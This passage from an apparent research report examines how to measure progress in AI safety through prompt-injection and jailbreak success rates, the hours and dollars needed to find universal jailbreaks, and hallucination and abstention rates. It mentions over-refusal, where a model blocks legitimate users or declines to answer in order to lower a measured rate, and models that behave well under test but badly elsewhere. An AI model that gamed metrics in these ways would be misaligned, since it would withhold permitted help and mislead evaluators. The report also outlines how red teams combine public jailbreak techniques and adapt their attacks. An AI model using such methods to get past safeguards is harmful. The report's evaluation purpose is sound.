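The record for prompt injection is shorter, and much of it comes from one developer. VentureBeat compared the safety reports that developers publish with their models and found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for several limits on the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks, and Google gave no prompt-injection rates for Gemini 3.

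The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark results for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A single attack attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with 10 attempts and 63 percent with 100. Competing models had rates as high as 92 percent.

That series ended in June 2026, when Anthropic switched to a new benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score on Gray Swan's older one for several releases. Gray Swan built the replacement with other developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. It extends a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people look for attacks on AI agents. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks that worked on many different models. Anthropic reports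 results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts, so the attempt budgets don't match the old ones either.

| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.8% |

Opus 5 came out about two months after Opus 4.8 and cut the attack success rate by more than half, while GPT 5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT 5.5. A single attempt succeeded against GPT 5.6 Sol 3.1 percent of the time, a higher rate than attackers achieved against Opus 5 with 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so the comparison does not obviously favour Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model as the company's most robust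 so far on this benchmark.

Rates also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 web browser scenarios. Combining these results into a single curve for prompt injection requires deciding how to weight each setting.

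### Reasons to doubt the trend

Two jailbreak results from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, look like rapid progress. Its benchmark measures the *resilience gap*, which is how far the share of safe responses to harmful requests falls when the same requests are made with a jailbreak. The gap for text models was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0. In version 1.0, unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent without a jailbreak to 18.65 percent with one.

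Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, warn against taking this as evidence that models have become safer. MLCommons changed the models, the requests, the attacks and the judge between the two versions. The three smaller models in version 1.0 still have an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure, which leaves an average of about zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The researchers cannot yet say whether these models resisted the attacks, misunderstood the altered requests or gave answers the judge could not decode.

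The judge also makes mistakes. On 859 responses labelled by people, it marked 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because even a perfectly safe model would then appear to give unsafe responses 37.9 percent of the time, and the measured rates are only 11 and 19 percent. The judge must make mistakes less often on the benchmark, but nobody knows how much less often, so the gap cannot be corrected for them.

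A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much, much as a robust image classifier can make more errors on ordinary pictures. In Anthropic's tests of direct requests to its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.4 percent versus 89.0 percent), but it also failed to help with more of the legitimate ones (8.5 percent versus 0.2 percent). Researchers who report only an attack success rate leave out these failures on legitimate requests.

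The most serious reason for doubt is that most of these tests use attacks people developed against earlier models, and developers have had time to train against them. MLCommons chose its attack settings by trying them on three older models. Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks do not change when a new model comes out. Even the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test, which learns from its failures, had learned on earlier models before it was used on Opus 5. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security. When it published the Opus 5 results, it had not yet opened that model to outside attackers in its usual bug bounty.

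The coding results show how a change in the attack can make a trend misleading. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of zero in February 2026. In the July test, the same kind of attack worked on the newer Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of attempts and in 23 of the 40 scenarios. Opus 4.8 may have been weaker, but a harder test seems more likely. The rate then fell to 0.56 percent with Opus 5. A plot of the three rates would show safety collapsing and then recovering, though neither may have happened.

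*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) broke defences that had low published attack success rates by adapting its attacks to them. Many image defences also failed when they were re-tested. These failures are a reason to treat a low success rate for old attacks as an upper limit on a model's safety.

The falling rates are still good evidence that some developers have become much better at blocking attacks they know about. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is especially useful because both models faced the same attacks, budget and scoring. The evidence about new attacks is much weaker. To measure resistance to them, testers have to let skilled people adapt their attacks to each model and record how many hours or dollars a successful jailbreak takes. None of these studies measures the research effort behind the improvements, so they can't be used to estimate r.

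## The time and money needed to break a model's safeguards

Some evaluators now directly measure how many hours a successful attack takes a skilled person, or how much the attacker pays in fees to use the model.

The time and money needed to carry out an attack suit a progress curve better than the attack's success rate does. A success rate cannot fall below zero, so a good defence soon runs out of room to improve, while the time and money needed can keep doubling. These measures also have a true zero, because a model that gives harmful answers without any attack takes no time or money to break. Ratios are therefore meaningful, as the formula for returns requires a result that can double. Time and money also help to show who could carry out the attack. A safeguard that takes an expert a week to break will stop most people who want to misuse the model, even if it does not stop the expert.

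Developers have begun to rate jailbreaks partly by the effort they require from an attacker. Two of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks are how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack and how hard the jailbreak is to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale in November 2026 that also considers how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

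### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known figure for the effort needed to break a model's safeguards is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models. The institute's red team, which plays the part of attackers, looked for a *universal jailbreak*, one method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it was trained to refuse. The team tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse.

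An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well, but the second took roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A table that recorded only whether each system could be broken would show no progress.

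The UK government described the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Two measurements six months apart can't show whether the time needed to break the safeguards rose steadily, jumped once or has since stopped rising. If it rose steadily, it doubled about every five weeks, and another year at that pace would bring it to some 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

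The difference may not even be due to time, because the institute did not name the systems and they may come from different developers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the red team's work, gives further comparisons, which the table shows alongside the famous one.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 |
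| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Latest models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Open and closed weights | – | – | 15 |

The effort needed to break safeguards can differ tenfold between current models from two developers. If the earlier system came from a developer with weaker safeguards, much of the 40-fold gain would reflect the difference between companies rather than progress over time.

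Luck also affects the measured ratio, because the institute reports only one time for each system. If an expert had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching, a measured ratio of 40 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to about 1,600. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since the team broke the first system with an attack it already knew.

The ratio could also understate how much the safeguards improved. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks, so it may have been more skilled by the time it tested the second system. He calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

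More measurements would settle some of this, but the institute may not be able to get them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two companies might not give the institute access to new models. Their models are among the best defended, so a series without them would no longer track the best result so far.

### Uneven protection

The gap between topics has two likely causes. Some safeguards, such as a separate model that monitors conversations, cover only one kind of misuse. Biological misuse may be easier to block than other kinds of misuse because fewer of the requests have a harmless purpose. A curve for biology could therefore rise steeply while one for the same models on other topics hardly moved.

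Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to protect. A user can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute has seen less progress in protecting these models, although early evidence suggests that leaving some harmful material out of the training data helps.

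Even so, the institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are worth having. A given level of capability gets cheaper to reproduce over time, so someone will eventually offer it without safeguards. Until then, safeguards that are slow and expensive to break give society time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, set out to measure the cost of breaking several developers' safeguards in a comparable way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round, from July 2026. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program picked 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

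The researchers tried every candidate jailbreak on a few harmful requests in each of five fields and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tested the rest on 24 new requests per field and then on the full set of 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the full set for a field. Three automated judges scored the answers. They missed about 24 percent of the successes that people identified, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher.

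The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search that used the red-teamer's candidates tried half as many combinations and found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

To put a price on this, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who works through the random candidates one at a time:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

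The attacker tries each candidate attack 8 times and drops it if it works less than half the time. A candidate that passes is tried 103 times in all, enough to establish that it is reliable. The full formula also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick expose fewer weaknesses than ten different tricks.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
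|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline prices are lower because it divides the money spent on the search by the number of jailbreaks found. That gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini across all fields. The group bases its claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold on the gap between $58 and $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also gives $24 for Grok in the cyber field. The choice of method matters a lot, since cyber is Grok's cheapest field by simple division but, in the table, the most expensive of the four where its safeguards were broken.

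The same announcement wrongly describes the $58 attack as working in every field. The paper requires success in only one field, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the prices. Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, including the number of attempts an attacker needs to confirm a jailbreak, which ranged from 21 to 441. The prices rose roughly in line with that number, but the order of the models stayed the same. The prices also leave out wages and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they can't be reliably converted into the institute's expert hours.

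### What "over $14,000" means

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, calculated from a test in which none of the random candidates worked. If something fails 1,000 times in a row, you can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. An attacker would therefore have to test at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works, and testing that many would cost $14,200.

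All 12 cells without a jailbreak contain the same number, including the biology cells for Grok and Gemini, so that number gives little indication of how strong a particular model's safeguards are. Claude Fable 5 may be far harder to break in biology than Grok 4.5, or only slightly harder, and the entries would be identical.

The bound may also be too high. Timm and colleagues give $14,200 both for the attacker who drops bad candidates after 8 attempts and for one who tries every candidate 103 times. By their formula, the first attacker should spend about a thirteenth as much on a model that nearly always refuses, which would put the bound near $1,100. The best models would still be clearly ahead, but the gap between them and Grok's cheapest field in the table would be at least 11-fold instead of about 140-fold.

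More importantly, the bound covers only attacks from this toolkit. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's answers, which can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Automated attacks can also bring the cost down again. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced one that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

The leaderboard cannot show whether the two best models improved on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because none of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another test suggests that Anthropic's model did improve. SC Media reports that an automated attacker with up to 400 turns succeeded on 56.6 percent of mostly simple cyber tasks against Opus 4.8 and 5.4 percent against Fable 5. The cost of breaking a model's safeguards has no upper limit in principle, but a test can only measure it up to the test's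 own budget.

Progress is mixed lower on the leaderboard, where change can still be measured. The red-teamer's candidates included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

A bug bounty for Fable 5, which invited outsiders to attack the model, gives a similar bound in hours. According to SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. By the same rule as before, a universal jailbreak would take such participants more than 300 hours on average. The large increase from 7 hours may overstate the progress, because bounty hunters may be less skilled than the institute's experts and the two groups attacked different sets of safeguards.

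FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models as recent as November 2026, but it reports attack success rates, the chance that a single attempt succeeds (for example, 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse). These rates cannot extend a curve of the time and money needed to break safeguards.

### Defensive effort and returns

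Capability accounted for just under 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097) in a public competition the institute ran with Gray Swan. The institute measured capability by each model's score on GPQA, a commonly used test. Davies notes that the more capable models did tend to be slightly more robust, but that the effect was tiny beside a 40-fold difference. Many people had expected models to become harder to jailbreak as they became more intelligent, because they would understand when someone was trying to misuse them.

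DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an example of a newer model that is no safer than its predecessor. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, found that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous model still worked on it unchanged.

The institute attributes robustness mostly to how much effort and money a company puts into building, testing and deploying defences. The best evidence is the 30-fold gap between topics within one model, which differences in capability cannot explain. The leaderboard also fits this explanation, since Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic and OpenAI began to deploy in mid-2025.

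The explanation is plausible, but the institute has not published a measure of effort to test it against. Some of the steps companies take to make their models harder to attack are also not research. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber filters to block more doubtful requests than on earlier models, which stops more attackers but also more legitimate users. FAR.AI says the weaker developers could close the gap with defences that others have already described and used. If they did, the time and money needed to break their models would rise sharply without any new discovery.

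OpenAI gives one of the few figures for the effort spent on safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 such chips running for a year. The figure covers only part of the work on one release, and it can't be compared with the cost of an attack, because the leaderboard's attacks broke neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor its predecessor.

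Without a record of effort, we can't estimate returns from even a perfectly measured 40-fold gain. A 40-fold gain is a little over five doublings. If cumulative effort quadrupled over the same six months, r would be about 2.7. If cumulative effort also grew 40-fold, which is possible because companies had only just begun to fund this kind of defence, r would be 1.

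## Hallucination rates

Robust accuracy, attack success rates and the cost of a jailbreak all measure failures that an attacker causes. Language models also fail without an attacker, by giving false answers to ordinary questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a popular chatbot that, when asked for the title of a researcher's PhD thesis, confidently gave three different answers, all wrong.

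*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A statement can be false about the world, or it can be unfaithful to a document that the user supplied. A summary can be true but unfaithful, for example if it says that water is odourless when the passage says that water has a smell. Each kind has its own tests, and the two rates have moved differently.

### Summaries of a supplied document

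Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has published a leaderboard of how often AI models write summaries that are unfaithful to the source. Each model summarises a set of articles. A small AI model called HHEM, which detects hallucinations, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

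hallucination rate = summaries that HHEM flags / articles that the model summarised

The denominator leaves out articles that the model declined to summarise, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the best models includes only those that summarised at least 95 percent of the articles.

Rates fell after 2023 until the leading models clustered near zero. TheDayAfterAI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* gives a typical figure for the top of the old leaderboard. The test used about 1,000 articles, so 0.7 percent is about seven bad summaries. On another 1,000 similar articles, the same model could easily have produced three or fourteen, so the order of the best models no longer meant much.

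In late 2025 Vectara replaced the test with one that has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Half of the passages in the old test had between 106 and 380 words. About half of the new articles are complex texts such as technical manuals. Vectara also rewrote the prompt and now instructs the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge.

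Leading models did far worse on the new test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3 percent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out with some of the best reasoning scores of any model, was at 13.6 percent.

If you joined the two series, the lowest hallucination rate would appear to rise almost fivefold in a few weeks, though only the test had changed. The falling part of the curve also has a break, because Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* introduced a new detector in 2024 and a new leaderboard that used it. Vectara ran many of the older models on the new articles, so a statistician could try to link the two series through the models they share. That would work only if a model's old rate predicted its new one, but the old rates of the best models were mostly noise.

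Gemini 3 Pro may score poorly partly because it has more outside knowledge to add to a summary, and the new prompt forbids additions even when they are true. Bao and colleagues found something similar in older models. Their annotators labeled a hallucination "benign" if the passage didn't support it but a reader would accept or even welcome it. On their deliberately difficult sample, 49 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted hallucination. Counting benign and debatable hallucinations as well raised the figure to 84 percent and moved the model from fourth place to seventh out of ten.

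### How far to trust the detector

FaithBench mainly tested the detectors. Bao and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, took summaries by ten models from the company's own leaderboard and had 11 people, most of them experts in the subject, mark the hallucinations. This gave them 660 labeled summaries. They then measured each detector's *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of its accuracy on hallucinated summaries and on faithful ones, and is 50 percent for random guessing.

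HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7 percent, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo with a simple prompt, scored 57.7 percent. These figures are low partly because the researchers chose passages on which popular detectors disagreed and left out those where most summaries were easy to judge. Detectors do better on ordinary summaries, though Bao and colleagues still put their accuracy below 80 percent on two earlier benchmarks. The experts also found the task hard. In the first round of labelling, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it improved a lot only after they discussed the disputed cases.

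The leaderboard's ranking was much more reliable than the detector. Bao and colleagues ranked the ten models by the human labels, counting both unwanted and debatable hallucinations. The top four were in the same order as on Vectara's leaderboard, and no model moved by more than one place. HHEM therefore seems good enough to separate models whose hallucination rates are far apart.

HHEM is much less useful for measuring rates near zero, for the same reason that judge errors distort jailbreak tests. If a detector wrongly flags one faithful summary in a hundred, a model that never hallucinates will get a rate of 1 percent, which is worse than the 0.7 percent that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored. The last part of the fall on the old leaderboard could have come from models writing in a style that HHEM flags less often.

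In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) propose replacing HHEM with a language-model judge that is given examples of hallucinations labelled by people. They report that it judges much more reliably, and they have built a second leaderboard that uses it. Vectara's main leaderboard still used HHEM after its articles were changed.

### Answers from memory

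Tests of the other kind of hallucination ask factual questions without giving the model a document. OpenAI's SimpleQA asks short questions that each have a single right answer, and a language model grades the responses. OpenAI published the results for two of its models as shares of all the questions. The last two rows of the table show the same results with other denominators.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
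|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

OpenAI uses the first of the three wrong-answer rates as its hallucination rate, though all three are reasonable measures. The first is how often someone who asks the model a question will get a false answer. The second is how likely an answer is to be false once the model has given one. The third shows what the model does when it doesn't know. GPT-5-thinking-mini is moderately better than o4-mini by the second measure and three times better by the third.

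AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses the third. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. The models had no search or other tools, and were told in the prompt that not answering was better than answering wrongly.

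Another language model graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question asking for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Comparing a short answer with a reference answer is easier than checking a summary against a long article, so grading errors are probably a smaller problem here than on Vectara's leaderboard.

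The two main formulas are

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines the hallucination rate the same way. The denominator leaves out correct answers, so a model that gets half the questions right and has a rate of 88 percent is wrong on 44 percent of all questions, not 88 percent.

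### Abstention

*Abstention* means declining to answer a question because the model lacks the information. It can greatly change a model's hallucination rate even when its knowledge stays the same.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | 44 | 25 |
| Abstained | 6 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 44/50 = 88% | 25/50 = 50% |
| Net score | 6 | 25 |

Model B gives no more correct answers than Model A, but its hallucination rate is 38 percentage points lower because it answers "I don't know" 19 more times.

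Google's models did almost exactly this. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 50 percent for its successor three months later. Accuracy was about the same, at 53 percent. The net score rose by 17 points, close to what the formulas predict from the extra abstentions alone.

Model B has some ability to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and this directly benefits users. If Model A had abstained at random on 19 of the 94 questions it attempted, it would have lost about ten correct answers, whereas Model B lost none.

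The rate is still easy to game if nobody looks at accuracy. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested, because only three scored above zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' site was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with little factual knowledge.

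A less obvious flaw in the formula is that a curve of the hallucination rate alone can get worse because a model has improved. Suppose Model B learns the answers to ten of the questions on which it used to abstain. It now has 60 right, 25 wrong and 15 abstentions, so its hallucination rate rises by 12.5 points to 25/40, or 62.5 percent, even though it gives ten more true answers and no more false ones.

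### Why models guess

Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave the best-known explanation in *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025). The first of its two parts is about *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The paper proves that pretraining produces a model that makes errors even if the text contains none. Producing a valid answer is in some sense harder than judging whether a given answer is valid, because the model implicitly has to make that judgment about every answer it might give. A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it has no way to work out a particular person's birthday if it has rarely or never seen it, because birthdays follow no pattern.

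Later training ought to teach the model to say when it doesn't know. According to the second part of the argument, such training often fails because most benchmarks count only right answers. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday scores zero for abstaining, but has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it picks a date. Developers want good scores, so they end up with models that guess.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

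p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, it pays when the model is more than 50 percent sure. A test for medical advice might set the penalty at 9, and then a model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent sure.

OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain, but that adding a few specialised tests won't fix the problem, so it wants developers to change the scoring of all the main benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees that accuracy-only grading encourages guessing, but limits this criticism to tests of factual knowledge, because an attempt at a new software feature can be useful even if it might not work. This limit seems right, since a programmer can run the code and see it fail, whereas a false date looks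 just like a true one.

Events since then fit the first half of OpenAI's conclusion better than the second. OpenAI expected a good hallucination test to have little effect while hundreds of benchmarks still rewarded guessing. AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, and within a year both Google and OpenAI had released models with hallucination rates about 40 points lower than their predecessors'. One explanation is that AA-Omniscience counts towards a ranking that developers care about. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it makes up 15 percent of the firm's intelligence index, with 10 percent for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. The same index gives another 10 percent to HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam that does not penalize wrong answers, so the main scoreboards have changed only partly.

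The timing doesn't prove that AA-Omniscience caused the improvement. GPT-5-thinking-mini already abstained on half of SimpleQA before AA-Omniscience existed. Developers may also have taught their models to abstain mainly when a prompt invites it, as the AA-Omniscience prompt does. If so, the models would guess more in ordinary conversation than their scores suggest.

### Scores in late 2026

The best net score on AA-Omniscience's original questions rose quickly. It was 4.8 in November 2025, when Claude 4.1 Opus led. Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 33 in early 2026 and 44 by September.

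That series ended after less than a year, when Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions and a different grading model. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. It has published scores on both versions for the same models, so results are easier to compare across this change than across Vectara's. It also tested 86 models on questions it had made public and ones it had kept private, and they did about equally well on both, so memorised answers explain little of the scores.

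The table shows two of the leading models on version 1.1. The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones by the formulas above.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | About 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | About 5% | About 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | About 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. By these figures, Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a false answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better otherwise. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, but was not among the top three on net score. The formulas imply that it got no more than about 48 percent of the questions right.

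Anthropic's safeguards pass some of Fable's questions to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9 percent of the questions in its test of the earlier Claude Fable 5, so that score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

A curve of the lowest hallucination rate would be much less informative than a curve of the net score. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported on the original questions was 17 percent in spring 2026 and 1 percent by September, the latter from the tiny MiniCPM5-1B. The site's early-2026 page listed 0 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus, although the model's launch results imply almost 50 percent. A single wrong entry like that would have kept a curve of the lowest rate at zero permanently.

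### Search, knowledge or abstention

A model gives fewer false answers from memory if it knows more or if it abstains more often when it doesn't know. The share of all questions that it gets wrong is

share wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

so the two causes can be separated whenever both figures are available. Four recent pairs of models show that developers have used both routes.

| Older and newer model | Knowledge | Hallucination rate |
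|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Higher | 88% to 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | About the same | 88% to 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 | Higher | 36% to 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 4 points higher | 92% to 51% |

The first pair comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which reports that the new model knew more than the old one but was just as likely to guess when it didn't know. With Claude Opus 5, the two causes had opposite effects. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model answers more often when it is uncertain but scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 overall, so it must have known considerably more. The flaw in the formula could also explain some of the rise in its hallucination rate, because a model's rate goes up when it learns answers it used to withhold.

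Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the figures for the last pair. If GPT-5.6 Sol got about half the questions right, the 4 extra points of accuracy would have cut its false answers by 8 percent. The lower hallucination rate would have cut them by about 45 percent, so most of the improvement came from guessing less.

AA-Omniscience doesn't allow search tools, so they didn't affect these results, but they matter a lot in ordinary use. OpenAI says some models now get close to 100 percent on SimpleQA. They probably look the answers up, since GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini did so badly on the same questions.

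It is harder to say how much search contributed to the improvement in everyday use. In 2025, OpenAI checked the factual claims in answers to real ChatGPT requests, with web browsing switched on for every model.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
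| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The thinking version of GPT-5 made false claims at about a third of o3's rate, as a share of all claims. Both models had search, so adding it can't explain the difference. GPT-5 also made almost as many correct claims per response as o3, so it didn't improve mainly by saying less. The difference may have come from broader knowledge, better searching or more careful checking of answers, but these figures can't separate the three.

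Google DeepMind (2025) compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model's error rate was 55 percent lower on questions that the models could research and 35 percent lower on questions they had to answer from memory. The larger fall on the first set suggests that the newer model was better at using search as well as more knowledgeable. Both models had a hallucination rate of 88 percent on AA-Omniscience, so a chart of that rate would have shown no progress while Google's models became much more accurate.

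The distinction between knowledge and abstention also matters for estimating returns to alignment research. A model usually knows more because its developer has made it more capable, whereas teaching it to admit ignorance is closer to alignment work. The fastest improvement has been in admitting ignorance, but a fall of 38 points in three months looks more like developers fixing a neglected problem than steady progress, and they can't repeat it many times. Gemini 4 Carbon already answers only about 5 percent of the questions wrongly, so abstaining more could raise its net score by at most another 5 points, while learning the answers to the questions it now misses could raise it by about 46.

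Estimating r from the fall in the hallucination rate requires a record of the effort that produced it. Even with that record, the estimate would depend on the choice of measure. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, accuracy did not improve, the share of questions answered wrongly fell by a little over 40 percent, and the net score more than doubled.

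## Reconstruction quality of sparse autoencoders

The previous four measures score a model's outputs. Interpretability researchers instead study what happens inside a model, partly because a model could behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. Their most popular tool of recent years is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), and an easy score to track is how closely an SAE reproduces the model's internal activity. This score improved quickly in 2024. Researchers later found in experiments that an SAE can reproduce the activity well and still miss most of the features they want it to find.

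### How an SAE works

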